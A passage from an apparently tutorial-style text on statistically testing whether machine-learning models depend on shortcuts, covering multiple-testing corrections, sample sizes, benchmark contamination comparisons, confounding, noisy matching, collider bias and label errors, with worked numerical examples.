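The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a tester with 100 slices would require a p-value below 0.0005. This keeps the chance of any false flag below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of flags that are false, which is a weaker guarantee but lets the tester find more real problems.

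Slice Finder uses α-investing, which doesn't require the tester to know the number of tests in advance. The tool starts with a budget of false-positive risk. Each test draws on this budget, and each significant result adds to it. Slice Finder tests the simplest and largest slices first and risks the whole budget on each test, on the assumption that the real problems will turn up early. One non-significant result could therefore leave little or nothing for later slices. On the census data, α-investing identified the problematic slices slightly more accurately than the other two methods.

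These corrections are valid only if the tester counts every slice examined, including those rejected by eye. In *meval*, a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results. One safeguard is to search for slices in one part of the data and test them on another, as Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) do in *SubROC*.

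The choice of metric also affects whether a model is flagged. When Sutariya and Petersen tested a skin-lesion classifier, its accuracy differed significantly between groups but its AUC did not. The accuracy differences seemed to arise mainly because malignant lesions were more common in some groups than in others.

### How many examples the test needs

A small slice can hide a real gap. To find out how many examples are enough, the tester chooses the smallest gap worth detecting and the *power*, the probability of detecting a gap of that size. For accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₀, a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, the number needed in each slice is approximately

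*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For 80% against 75%, this is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,090. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number:

| Accuracy on the two slices | Examples needed in each slice |
|---|---|
| 80% and 70% | 290 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,090 |
| 80% and 77.5% | 4,200 |
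| 80% and 79% | 25,600 |

Few matched slices are this large. With 30 photographs in each slice, the minimum that Plumb and colleagues set for the racket detector and similar cases, a test has 80% power only for gaps of about 33 points or more (80% against 47%). A Bonferroni correction for testing 100 slices raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.48, so telling 80% from 75% then takes about 2,600 examples in each slice.

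Matching in pairs can reduce these numbers, because part of what makes an example hard affects both members of a pair. Let *g* be the gap and *d* the share of pairs in which the model gets one right and the other wrong. The number of pairs needed is about

*n* = 7.85 × (*d* − *g*²) / *g*².

If the matching were useless, the scores in a pair would be unrelated. For accuracies of 80% and 75%, *d* would then be 35%, and the tester would still need about 1,090 pairs. If good matching reduced *d* to 25%, 780 pairs would be enough, and at 15%, 460 would be enough. To benefit from this reduction, the tester must use a test for paired data, such as McNemar's, rather than one that treats the slices as independent.

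### Comparing the gap with a reference

A tester can use random slices instead of a formula to measure how large a gap arises when the shortcut plays no part. Siegl and colleagues draw 1,000 random subsets of the test data, each matching the original slice in size and in its balance of positives and negatives. Their p-value is the share of these subsets on which the model's performance is at least as exceptional as on the original slice. This method handles unusual metrics and imbalanced classes without further assumptions. But 1,000 draws can't measure a probability below 0.001, so a tester who needs a p-value under 0.0005 has to draw more.

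Random slices differ only by chance, whereas photographs with people differ from other photographs in many ways, so a stricter reference is the gap for a *placebo* feature, an object that shouldn't affect racket detection. The tester might match and compare photographs with and without a clock, then do the same for fifty other such objects. If many of those gaps are as large as the one for people, a gap of that size is not unusual for this dataset.

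A third reference is a control model that could not have learned the shortcut. The tester runs both models on the same slices and subtracts the control's gap from the suspect model's. If one slice is harder for both models, the subtraction removes some of the gap caused by that difficulty, or all of it if the difficulty affects both equally. The control should therefore resemble the suspect model in everything except its exposure to the shortcut.

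*The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) comes close to this ideal by comparing models whose training data included test questions against versions of the same models trained without them. On the maths benchmark GSM8K, the two versions differed little right after pre-training, but the gap grew after further training. A model that passes before fine-tuning may therefore need to be tested again afterwards.

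### False flags, misses and "no significant gap"

How strict a rule should be depends on what its mistakes cost. Suppose that *F* is the cost of following up a false flag, *M* is the cost of missing a real shortcut, and *p* is the probability that the model depends on the shortcut, given the evidence so far. Flagging has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and not flagging costs *pM*. Flagging is therefore cheaper whenever

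*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false flag, the tester should flag any model with more than a 5% chance of depending on the shortcut.

If a team tests 200 suspected shortcuts and 20 are real, a rule with 80% power at the 5% level would flag 16 of the real ones and about 9 of the others, so more than a third of the flags would be false. That rate is acceptable if the team follows up a flag by spending an afternoon covering people in images with grey boxes, but too high if it responds by retraining the model.

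A non-significant gap is weak evidence that a model is free of the shortcut. If accuracy is 80% on one slice and 78% on the other, with 100 examples in each, the 95% interval for the gap runs from −9 to +13 points. The observed gap is not significant, but the true gap could easily be 10 points.

To conclude that there is no meaningful gap, the tester needs an *equivalence test*. The tester first chooses a margin, say 5 points, below which a gap would not matter. The tester then usually runs two one-sided tests, one against a gap of +5 points or more and one against a gap of −5 points or less, and concludes that the slices are equivalent only if both possibilities are rejected. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −5 and +5. If the model's true accuracy is 80% on both slices, a 5-point margin requires about 1,100 examples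 per slice for 80% power, and a 2-point margin requires about 6,850.

### Test questions seen in training

Language model developers have published many comparisons of this kind, because their training data often contains questions from the benchmarks they report. The suspected shortcut is having seen the question before. Developers sort benchmark questions into groups by how much of their text appears in the training data, then compare the model's scores between the groups.

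*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, called a question "dirty" if it shared a run of words with any training document, and "clean" otherwise. The run was 8 to 13 words long for most benchmarks. The paper treated a clean score more than 1% or 2% worse than the score on the whole benchmark as a sign that the model might have overfitted to questions it had seen. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) repeated the analysis with a cut-off of 1%.

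This rule compares the clean questions with the whole benchmark, so it measures something smaller than the gap:

overall score − clean score = share of dirty questions × (dirty score − clean score).

On HellaSwag, a test of completing short descriptions, GPT-3 was right on 86.2% of the 152 dirty questions and 79.2% of the 9,890 clean ones. Despite this 7-point gap, removing the dirty questions lowered the overall score by only 0.1 points. The rule can show whether seen questions inflated the reported score, but it can easily miss a model that does better on the few questions it has seen.

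The GPT-3 researchers also warned that the clean questions might differ from the rest in difficulty. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, GPT-3 scored 89.9% on 526 dirty questions and 79.3% on 1,312 clean ones. Removing the dirty questions lowered the score by a similar amount for a model 25 times smaller, which had much less capacity to memorise, so they suspected that the questions crowdworkers had copied from the web were simply easier. They couldn't prove this, so they marked the PIQA result with an asterisk.

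Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) counted a token (a word or part of a word) as contaminated if it fell within a sufficiently long run that also appeared in the training data, with up to four mismatches allowed. It classed questions with less than 20% contaminated tokens as clean and those with at least 80% as dirty. It judged a benchmark to be affected by contamination only if the scores on four subsets (clean, not clean, dirty and not dirty) all lay more than two standard errors from the average expected for random subsets of the same size. HellaSwag and the humanities questions in MMLU met this test, and the humanities questions also slightly raised the largest model's overall MMLU score.

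The four comparisons provide less assurance than they seem to. The clean and not-clean questions together make up the whole benchmark, so if a model scores below its average on one group, it must score above it on the other. All four conditions would also hold if the model memorised nothing and the questions found online were easier. The gap between dirty and clean HellaSwag questions was 13.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 12.2 points for the 70-billion-parameter model. By the reasoning applied to PIQA, this suggests a difference in difficulty, although the larger model also had less room to improve. On the MMLU humanities questions, the gap was 16.1 points for the smaller model and 23.6 for the larger one, which fits memorisation better.

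Researchers disagree about which way difficulty biases these comparisons. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely to appear verbatim in training data. But *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found that models sometimes did worse on questions that were online without their answers. On one benchmark, LLaMA 65B scored 0.485 on those questions and 0.636 on clean ones.

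Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, argued that no single cut-off suits every model and benchmark. For each pairing of model and benchmark, they tried a range of cut-offs and chose the one at which the overall score exceeded the clean score by the most standard errors. When they measured contamination by the length of the longest matching passage, they found a significant difference for 10 of 13 benchmarks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) adopted a similar procedure, but the procedure couldn't produce a good estimate for some benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, because too many questions overlapped with the training data.

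Choosing the cut-off that gives the largest difference raises the multiple-testing problem again, since the best of many cut-offs will look significant by chance more than 5% of the time. It also assumes that a larger difference means better detection of contamination. If the copied questions are easier, the chosen cut-off may instead be the one that best separates easy questions from hard ones. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons made after training can show only a correlation.

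### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers still use the older cut-offs. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) applied Llama 2's 20% and 80% thresholds to 24 benchmarks, though it measured overlap in strings of 50 characters. *IronLLM* (2026) calls a question contaminated if either of two overlap scores reaches its cut-off (0.8 for one, 0.5 for the other), checks borderline cases by hand, and reports results with and without the contaminated questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026) instead removed training documents that shared runs of eight tokens with the 18 benchmarks it reports. The paper notes that this method misses paraphrased or translated questions.

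According to the summary *Benchmark Contamination*, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview used a Claude model to estimate the probability that each solution to the coding test SWE-bench had come from memory. Anthropic then showed the results for a range of cut-offs, and the new model scored higher than the others at every one. Reporting a range avoids picking a convenient threshold, but the results still depend on how well the Claude model recognises memorised code.

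Most of the questions and answers in CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, were in the training data. Anthropic wrote altered versions of 100 questions, aiming to keep the difficulty about the same. Mythos Preview scored 83.2% on the originals and 85.1% on the altered versions, according to *Section 6*, another summary of the card. This makes heavy memorisation unlikely, but a score from 100 questions has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so memorisation could still have inflated the original score by a few points. Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro entirely because many of its images were in the training data and altered versions of equal difficulty were hard to make.

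Rewriting questions is much closer to an intervention than sorting them, because each question is compared with its own rewritten version. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* tests 47 public models on original and paraphrased versions of the same questions. It also compares models deliberately fine-tuned on test questions with controls fine-tuned only on the legitimate training questions. Contamination mostly raised the public models' scores by similar amounts, so it seldom changed their ranking.

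Even a well-run search can miss kinds of contamination it wasn't designed to find. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends reporting "no contamination detected" as a result limited by the method and access to the data.

### Chance error and bias

An observed gap has three components:

observed gap = effect + bias + chance error.

Flagging rules control only chance error, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the slices grow, while bias from a confounder stays the same. Suppose a model ignores the shortcut but scores 80% on the slice with it and 77% on the slice without it, because the examples without it are slightly harder. With 100 examples in each slice, a test at the 5% level would flag this model about 8% of the time. With 10,000 in each, it would flag the model almost every time.

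A higher minimum gap would not solve this, because bias can also produce a large gap. GPT-3's gap on PIQA was 10.6 points, about six standard errors from zero, and would have remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for thousands of tests. With ten times as many questions, the same gap would have been about 19 standard errors from zero, but it still would not have shown whether the model had memorised the copied questions or those questions were easier.

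## Why can a gap appear when the model ignores the shortcut?

The two slices contain different examples, and a model may do better on one set than on the other even if the shortcut has no influence on it. A little algebra separates this difference from the effect. Every example with the shortcut has its *M*(1) on record, and every example without it has its *M*(0), so

gap = E[*M*(1) | *S* = 1] − E[*M*(0) | *S* = 0].

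Now subtract and add E[*M*(0) | *S* = 1], the average score that the examples with the shortcut would get if someone took the shortcut out:

gap = (E[*M*(1) | *S* = 1] − E[*M*(0) | *S* = 1]) + (E[*M*(0) | *S* = 1] − E[*M*(0) | *S* = 0]).

The first bracket is the effect among the examples that have the shortcut. The second is the *baseline difference*, the gap between the two slices if neither had the shortcut. If the model ignores the shortcut, *M*(1) equals *M*(0) for every example, so the effect is zero and the whole gap is baseline difference. *difference in means* derives the same breakdown for treated and untreated people and calls the baseline difference "selection bias".

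In the invented set of four racket photographs, the gap was 100 points. Removing the player would change the result for one of the two photographs with people, so the effect among those two is 50 points. The model would then be right on one of them and on neither of the photographs without people, so the baseline difference is also 50 points. The gap exceeds the 25-point average effect over all four photographs partly because of this baseline difference and partly because the shortcut matters more in the photographs where it occurs. Cunningham's textbook chapter *Unconfoundedness* calls the second part heterogeneous treatment effect bias. It can't arise when the model ignores the shortcut, because the effect is then zero for every photograph.

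Matching removes the baseline difference only if the matched properties capture everything that matters.

### Difficulty

The examples in one slice may be harder to classify. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) discusses a study in which Larrazabal and colleagues trained chest X-ray classifiers only on women. For some conditions, including a collapsed lung, the classifiers still did worse on women than on men, so a shortage of women in the training data can't explain the gap. Petersen and colleagues suggest that breast tissue, which covers part of the chest in a frontal X-ray, may make the images harder to read. Better training can reduce errors caused by the model, but not errors caused by information missing from the image. A difference in disease severity between slices can also produce a gap, since advanced disease is often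 easier to see.

Suppose that a model ignores the shortcut and gets 95% of easy items and 65% of hard ones right. Of the items with the shortcut, 80% are easy, compared with 40% of the items without it. The model's accuracy on the two slices is then

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 65% = 89% with the shortcut, and

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 65% = 77% without it.

The slices differ by 12 points in accuracy even though the shortcut has no effect on the model. The model scores 95% on easy items and 65% on hard ones in both slices, so the gap arises because one slice has a larger share of easy items. It would disappear if the tester knew which items were easy and matched on that.

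### Matching on a noisy measure

In practice the tester has only a rating of difficulty. Say that it is right 80% of the time for easy and hard items alike, and that the tester matches on it so that half of each slice has a rating of "easy":

| | With the shortcut | Without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Truly easy, among items rated easy | 94% | 73% |
| Truly easy, among items rated hard | 50% | 14% |
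| Truly easy, in the matched slice | 72% | 44% |
| Accuracy on the matched slice | 86.62% | 78.05% |

About 8.6 of the 12 points remain even though the ratings balance perfectly, because the ratings are not equally reliable in the two slices. Most items with the shortcut are easy, so a rating of "hard" is wrong half the time in that slice, but only one time in seven in the other.

Pearl (2012) points out in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference* that adjusting for a noisy measure of a confounder leaves bias at any sample size, so adding more items would not reduce the gap. Collecting more ratings per item would reduce it. A majority vote of five independent ratings, for example, would be right 94% of the time and leave a gap of about 3.4 points.

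Matching on a noisy measure is usually better than not matching. *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (2016) reports that adjusting for a noisy yes-or-no measure generally reduces the bias if the measurement errors are unrelated to the treatment and the outcome. With more than two levels of difficulty, this result needs further assumptions, for instance that the confounder's effect is always in the same direction. *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (2024) is part of the research on when adjustment is guaranteed to reduce the bias.

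The noise does no harm when the shortcut is assigned using the noisy measurement itself. *Sensitivity analysis for bias due to a misclassfied confounding variable* (2019) describes a medical version, in which doctors choose treatments by looking at the faulty measurement. In a test set, a question writer might add hints mostly to questions rated "easy". Among questions with the same rating, the hints are then unrelated to true difficulty, so matching on the rating is enough however often it is wrong.

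Pearl also shows how to undo the bias when the error rates are known. In the example, if a share *p* of a slice is truly easy, then

share rated easy = 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*.

In the slice with the shortcut, 68% of the items are rated "easy", which gives the correct value, *p* = 0.8. The same calculation on the correctly answered items recovers the accuracies of 95% and 65% in both slices, and the gap disappears. But the correction amplifies random variation, and its accuracy depends on the assumed error rates. A tester who believed the rating was right 90% of the time would still find a gap of about 6 points.

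#### The ImageNet replication

Noisy matching accounts for most of a well-known drop in accuracy. Recht and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNet-v2, to resemble the original test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new set. One worry was that researchers had tuned their models to the old one over the years.

Recht and colleagues matched the two sets on selection frequency, the share of crowdworkers who agree that a photograph shows the object named in its label. Photographs with a high selection frequency are also easier for models to classify. The researchers estimated selection frequency from about ten workers per photograph, then chose new photographs from Flickr so that the estimates matched.

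*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains what went wrong with a comparison to coins. Suppose one pile holds trick coins that always land heads and another holds fair coins. If every coin is flipped ten times, about one in a thousand fair coins will land heads every time. Those fair coins now have the same record as the trick coins, but another ten flips would reveal the difference. The Flickr candidates probably had lower selection frequencies than the ImageNet images, because ImageNet's creators had already filtered out doubtful photographs. A high estimate was therefore more likely to be partly luck for a Flickr candidate than for an ImageNet image.

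Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-v2. The original estimates were 71% for ImageNet and 73% for ImageNet-v2, which had made ImageNet-v2 look slightly easier. Both averages rose partly because the new study screened its workers. Screening is unlikely to explain why the order reversed, because the workers couldn't tell which set a photograph came from.

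They then reweighted ImageNet-v2 to match ImageNet's selection frequencies:

| Method | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original matching | 11.7 points |
| Reweighting by the 40-worker estimates | 5.7 points |
| The same, with a jackknife correction for the remaining noise | 4.6 points |
| A statistical model of the true selection frequencies | 3.6 points |

The last estimate has a margin of 1.5 points either way. It implies that about 8 of the 11.7 points came from imperfect matching. The rest could reflect other differences between the photographs or some tuning to the old test set. The original data also suggest that imperfect matching increases the drop, which grew from 12 points to 14 when Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per photograph instead of ten.

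A balance check could not have detected this, because it would have relied on the same estimates used to select the photographs. The tester needs new measurements. In the difficulty example, if the matched items were rated again, independently and no more accurately than the first time, 63% of those with the shortcut would be rated easy, compared with 46% of the others.

### Label frequency and label errors

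Slices can also differ in how common each class is. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of fractures and correctly clears 70% of healthy hips. Its accuracy is 80% on a slice where half the patients have a fracture and 72% on one where a tenth do. The 8-point gap disappears if the tester compares the slices separately for fractures and healthy hips.

That comparison is not always enough. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) studied models that predict "no finding", meaning no sign of disease. They set the threshold so that 20% of all patients with a finding would wrongly get this result. Among Black patients, the rate was 23% in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR, two collections of chest X-rays. Networks can recognise a patient's race from a chest X-ray, so one possible explanation for the higher rates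 was that the models used race as a shortcut.

But the Black patients were younger on average and more likely to have no finding. Age and health are closely linked in these data. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) report in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning* that 9% of Black women over 40 in CheXpert had no finding, compared with 21% of those under 40. When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test sets to balance race, age and disease frequency, the rates for Black patients fell to 20% and 21%. The original gap in "no finding" is therefore weak evidence that the models used race.

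The result was less clear for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. On CheXpert, the false positive rate for Black patients was still 18% after resampling, compared with 21% for White and Asian patients. That difference could come from the model, or from something the resampling did not balance.

Errors in the answer key produce gaps too. If a task has two possible answers, the model's true accuracy is *a*, and a share *e* of the labels are wrong at random, then

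measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *a* − *e*(2*a* − 1).

A model that is right 90% of the time on both slices would score 88.4% on a slice where 2% of the labels are wrong and 82% on a slice where 10% are wrong. Petersen and colleagues cite a study of standard chest X-ray datasets in which the oldest patients had the most label errors, so a test of a shortcut that is more common in older patients could show a gap because of label errors alone.

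Systematic label errors are worse than random ones. Bernhardt and colleagues consider what happens if doctors overlook disease more often in one group of patients. More of that group's diseased scans will then be labeled "no finding", and a model that correctly detects the disease will be marked wrong. An accurate model can therefore show a gap between groups because the labels are less accurate in one of them. This is a realistic concern for CheXpert, whose labels come from software that reads radiologists' reports. For "no finding", the software's F1 score against radiologists was as low as 0.76, where 1 is perfect.

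Matching on patient characteristics doesn't correct wrong labels, so the tester has to relabel at least a sample from each slice, preferably using people who don't know what the model predicted.

### A second shortcut that travels with the first

A model may ignore the suspected shortcut but use something that usually accompanies it. Suppose that a racket detector ignores people and relies on tennis courts. It is right on 90% of photographs with a court and 60% of those without one. If 85% of the photographs with a person show a court, compared with 15% of the others, the gap for people is

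(90 − 60) × (0.85 − 0.15) = 21 points.

Covering the people would change nothing. Matching on courts would reveal this, but only if somebody thought to record them.

The second property need not be a shortcut. Petersen and colleagues give the example of a model that does badly on elderly patients. If more of the women than the men in the test set are elderly, the model will seem to do badly on women.

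The shortcut a model uses can show a smaller gap than a feature that merely occurs alongside it, so picking the suspect with the largest gap can identify the wrong one. In the racket example, the true gap for courts is 30 points. If a classifier labelled the courts and got one label in five wrong in each slice, the measured gap would shrink to 18 points, less than the 21 points for people.

*Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that learn by trial and error. Its goal is to identify which of an agent's observations are affected by its actions. In the paper's construction, a hidden cause drives both the agent's action and an irrelevant signal, while the action's real consequence is noisy. With suitable amounts of noise, the action might have a correlation of 0.91 with the irrelevant signal and only 0.71 with its real consequence.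 Choosing the action at random breaks its link with the hidden cause, so only the real consequence still responds to the action.

In experiments on a simulated running task with the hardest set of distractors, agents earned an average return of 33 when their inputs were chosen using a measure of statistical association, and 436 when they were chosen using tests with random actions.

### Selection of examples

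Selecting examples for a test set can link two previously unrelated properties. Suppose half the questions in a pool are easy, half contain the shortcut, and neither property depends on the other. To remove faulty questions, a benchmark's designers drop every question that a reference model gets wrong. Suppose also that the reference model gets a question right if it is easy or contains the shortcut.

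Every remaining question without the shortcut is then easy, because only easy questions could pass the filter without it, but only half of those with the shortcut are easy. A new model that ignores the shortcut, with the same 95% accuracy on easy questions and 65% on hard ones, would score 95% on the questions without the shortcut and 80% on those with it. A tester might take this gap of −15 points to mean that the shortcut lowers the model's accuracy. Statisticians call this *collider bias*. A collider is a variable with two causes, and here it is whether a question passes the filter, which depends on both its difficulty and the shortcut.

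A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, and it is faithful if it reflects how the model reached that answer. To test this, a researcher can change one step and check whether the final answer changes as it should. After the test, some published analyses of reasoning include only the questions that the model originally answered correctly. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) examines this filter.

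Let *A* be 1 if the answer changes as it should and 0 otherwise, and let *C* be 1 if the original answer was correct. The filtered score is the average of *A* where *C* = 1, which equals E[*AC*]/E[*C*]. Subtracting the score for all questions gives

filtered score − full score = E[*AC*]/E[*C*] − E[*A*] = Cov(*A*, *C*) / P(*C* = 1).

The covariance, Cov(*A*, *C*), is positive when correct answers and proper responses to the change tend to occur on the same questions. The filter then raises the score, and for a given covariance the increase is larger when the model gets fewer questions right.

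Pan and Pan measured the difference on arithmetic problems, where a program could calculate the right answer after any change, so they could score every question, including those the model had got wrong. GLM-5.3 answered 51.5% of 1,000 problems correctly. It responded properly to the change on 50.7% of all the problems and on 58.1% of those it had originally got right, a difference of 7.4 points. Three other models showed differences of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, though the two smallest could easily be chance. Pan and Pan counted missing answers as failures, which made the differences larger, but all four remained positive when they left those answers out.

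Difficulty accounts for part of the 7.4-point gap. The filter favours problems with fewer operations, on which GLM-5.3 also responded better to changes. Differences in the number of operations account for 42.8% of the gap, or 26.6% with another measure of difficulty. Neither figure is an estimate of difficulty's causal effect, and most of the gap remains unexplained.

Collider bias could contribute as well. If a model can reach the right answer by reasoning or by a shortcut, then the correct answers it reached without the shortcut must have come from reasoning. Pan and Pan detected no shortcut use in their main runs, so those runs don't test this explanation. The simplest version of their collider model also predicted differences 6 to 12 times as large as the ones they observed.

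Filtering examples can distort a matched-slice comparison by raising the two scores by different amounts. If the model gets nearly everything right on one slice, filtering by correctness hardly changes that slice's score but may raise the other's by several points. Pan and Pan recommend scoring every example whenever possible.

### Matching on something the shortcut influences

Besides hiding part of a real effect, matching on a property that the shortcut affects can create a gap where there was none.

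Suppose a model that ignores the shortcut scores 95% on easy items and 65% on hard ones. Half the items in each slice are easy, so it scores 80% on both slices. The tester then asks people to rate each item's difficulty with the shortcut visible. They rate the items without the shortcut perfectly, but the shortcut makes half the hard items in its slice look easy, so only two thirds of the items rated easy in that slice are truly easy. If the tester matches the slices so that half the items in each are rated easy, only a third of the items with the shortcut are truly easy, compared with half of those without it. The model now scores 75% with the shortcut and 80% without it, so matching has produced a gap of −5 points.

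The ratings in this example are wrong in only one slice, which makes them more harmful than ordinary noise. The tester can avoid this problem by having people rate the items before anyone adds the shortcut, or with the shortcut hidden.

### Why the best possible predictor can show a gap

Even a perfectly trained model can perform differently on two slices. Pfohl and colleagues prove this for groups of people using the best possible predictor, which outputs the true probability of each answer given its inputs. It still makes mistakes when the inputs leave the answer uncertain. On the hard items in the difficulty example, the likelier answer might have only a 65% chance of being right given the available information. No model could then exceed 89% accuracy on one slice and 77% on the other, and retraining would not close the gap.

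Whether a fairer comparison exists depends on how the data were generated. Pfohl and colleagues examine several causal structures and ask what a tester must hold fixed in each to make the performance difference disappear. Their results apply to slices if we replace group membership with the presence of the shortcut. "Features" here means everything in the input except the shortcut.

| How the slices differ | What to hold fixed | Which models should then show no gap |
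|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: the features determine how likely each answer is, in the same way in both slices, but the mix of features differs | The features | Any model that ignores the shortcut |
| Label shift: the answer shapes the features, in the same way in both slices, but the mix of answers differs | The answer | Any model that ignores the shortcut |
| Other structures: the same features imply different answers, or the same answer looks different | The model's own predicted probability | Only the best possible predictor that takes the shortcut into account |

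Predicting income from education and occupation could be a case of covariate shift. If two groups have different jobs, but people with the same education and job are equally likely to have a high income in both groups, the tester should match people on education and job before comparing the groups. Diagnosis from images is closer to label shift, since the disease produces the image. If the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both, the tester should match patients on whether they have the disease.

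A model that ignores the shortcut can still show a gap under covariate shift when the compared examples have the same answer, or under label shift when they have the same features. Pfohl and colleagues tested these predictions on simulated data, with 50,000 training examples and 20,000 test examples for each structure, and the results generally agreed with them.

Holding the predicted probability fixed checks whether, for example, a prediction of 70% comes true equally often in both slices. A model that uses the shortcut as well as possible will pass this check, so passing doesn't show that the model ignores the shortcut.

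The racket photographs probably belong in the last row of the table. As in label shift, the racket helps produce the image, but a racket in a player's hand looks different from one sticking out of a bag. Plumb and colleagues compared racket photographs only with other racket photographs to get their 45.4-point gap, so their comparison doesn't remove the baseline difference.

Holding both the features and the right answer fixed would prevent this gap under every structure in the table. A model that ignores the shortcut gives the same output for the same features, and if the right answer is also the same, it also gets the same score. For photographs, this would require pairs that differ only in the person.

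## Why can a model use the shortcut and show no gap?

A slice comparison can also show no gap when a model depends on the shortcut. The simplest case is a shortcut that helps on some examples in a slice and hurts on others, so the slice's average performance doesn't change.

### Help and harm that cancel

Suppose that a racket detector is more inclined to report a racket when a person is in the photograph. People then help it on photographs that contain a racket, which are the aligned examples, and mislead it on photographs that don't, which are the conflicting ones. With these invented accuracies, the gap disappears:

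| | With a person | Without a person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket in the photograph | 95% | 75% | +20 points |
| No racket | 55% | 75% | −20 points |
| Both kinds, in equal numbers | 75% | 75% | 0 |

Splitting the test set into four cells, by both the right answer and the shortcut, shows a 20-point difference in each direction. Plumb and colleagues split their photographs this way when they tested for people and rackets.

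An intervention that removes the people from the photographs would not reveal the shortcut either if the tester measured only overall accuracy. Accuracy would fall by 20 points on half the photographs and rise by 20 points on the other half, so the average change would also be zero. Comparing the detector's answers would reveal the shortcut, because the detector reports a racket in 70% of the photographs with people and 50% of those without.

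The two kinds of example need not be equally common. If a share *q* of the slice with the shortcut is aligned, and the slices are otherwise alike, the gap is zero whenever

*q* × gain on aligned examples = (1 − *q*) × loss on conflicting examples.

If a model is already accurate without the shortcut, using it can raise accuracy only a little on aligned examples but lower it a lot on conflicting ones. Suppose a model scores 90% on examples without the shortcut, 95% on aligned examples and 45% on conflicting ones. If 90% of the examples with the shortcut are aligned, the model's accuracy on that slice is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, so there is no gap between the two slices.

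The four cells would still show this, but a shortcut usually points to the right answer, so the conflicting cell often has too few examples to measure reliably. In a slice of 300 photographs, the conflicting cell would have only 30, and the margin of error on the 45% would be about 18 points either way.

A model can use a shortcut and show no gap when the test set has no examples in one of the slices to be compared. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) noticed in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of the carton photographs in its validation set do. Comparing slices of the validation set therefore could not have shown that the watermark helps models recognise cartons. When Li and colleagues added a similar watermark to every validation image, the average accuracy of the models they tested rose by 26.7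 points on cartons and fell by 10.7 points over all 1,000 classes.

### Harder examples in the slice with the shortcut

The baseline difference can also hide an effect. Suppose that a model gets 80% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, and that a hint in the wording adds 12 points to either. Question writers have put hints mostly in the hard questions, so 30% of the questions with hints are easy, compared with 70% of the others. The accuracies are then

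0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 50% + 12 = 71% with the hint, and

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71% without it.

Matching on difficulty would restore the 12-point gap. If the questions with hints were even harder, the unmatched gap would be negative, and the hint would seem to make the model worse.

Something like this probably happened in *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit that looks for flaws in multiple-choice tests. To find shortcuts, *BenchMarker* gave three language models only the answer choices and asked them to pick an answer and guess the question. It labelled an item as having a shortcut if the models picked the right answer but guessed the wrong question, since the choices must then have given the answer away in some way other than revealing the question. Ten models, tested on items from 12 benchmarks, averaged 77% both on items with shortcuts and on items without.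 In 11 of the 12 benchmarks, they did no better on the items with shortcuts.

Every cue that the method finds points to the right answer, so this result can't come from aligned and conflicting examples cancelling out. Balepur and colleagues take the similar accuracies as evidence that success from the choices alone overstates the shortcut problem. But they didn't match the items on difficulty, and their labelling rule puts some very easy items in the slice without shortcuts. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the models could answer 83% of the items from the choices alone, but only 6% counted as having shortcuts. In most of the other cases, the models had worked out what the question was. Accuracy was 60% on the TruthfulQA items with shortcuts and 78% on those without. A cue that points to the right answer is unlikely to lower accuracy by 18 points, so the items with shortcuts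 were probably harder for other reasons.

### Mislabelled slices

Random labelling errors multiply the gap by 1 − 2*r* when both slices have the same share *r* of wrong labels, but the shares often differ. Call the share of "with" labels that are correct the PPV (positive predictive value) and the share of "without" labels that are correct the NPV (negative predictive value). If the model's true accuracies are *A*₁ with the shortcut and *A*₀ without it, the measured ones are

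labelled "with": PPV × *A*₁ + (1 − PPV) × *A*₀

labelled "without": (1 − NPV) × *A*₁ + NPV × *A*₀.

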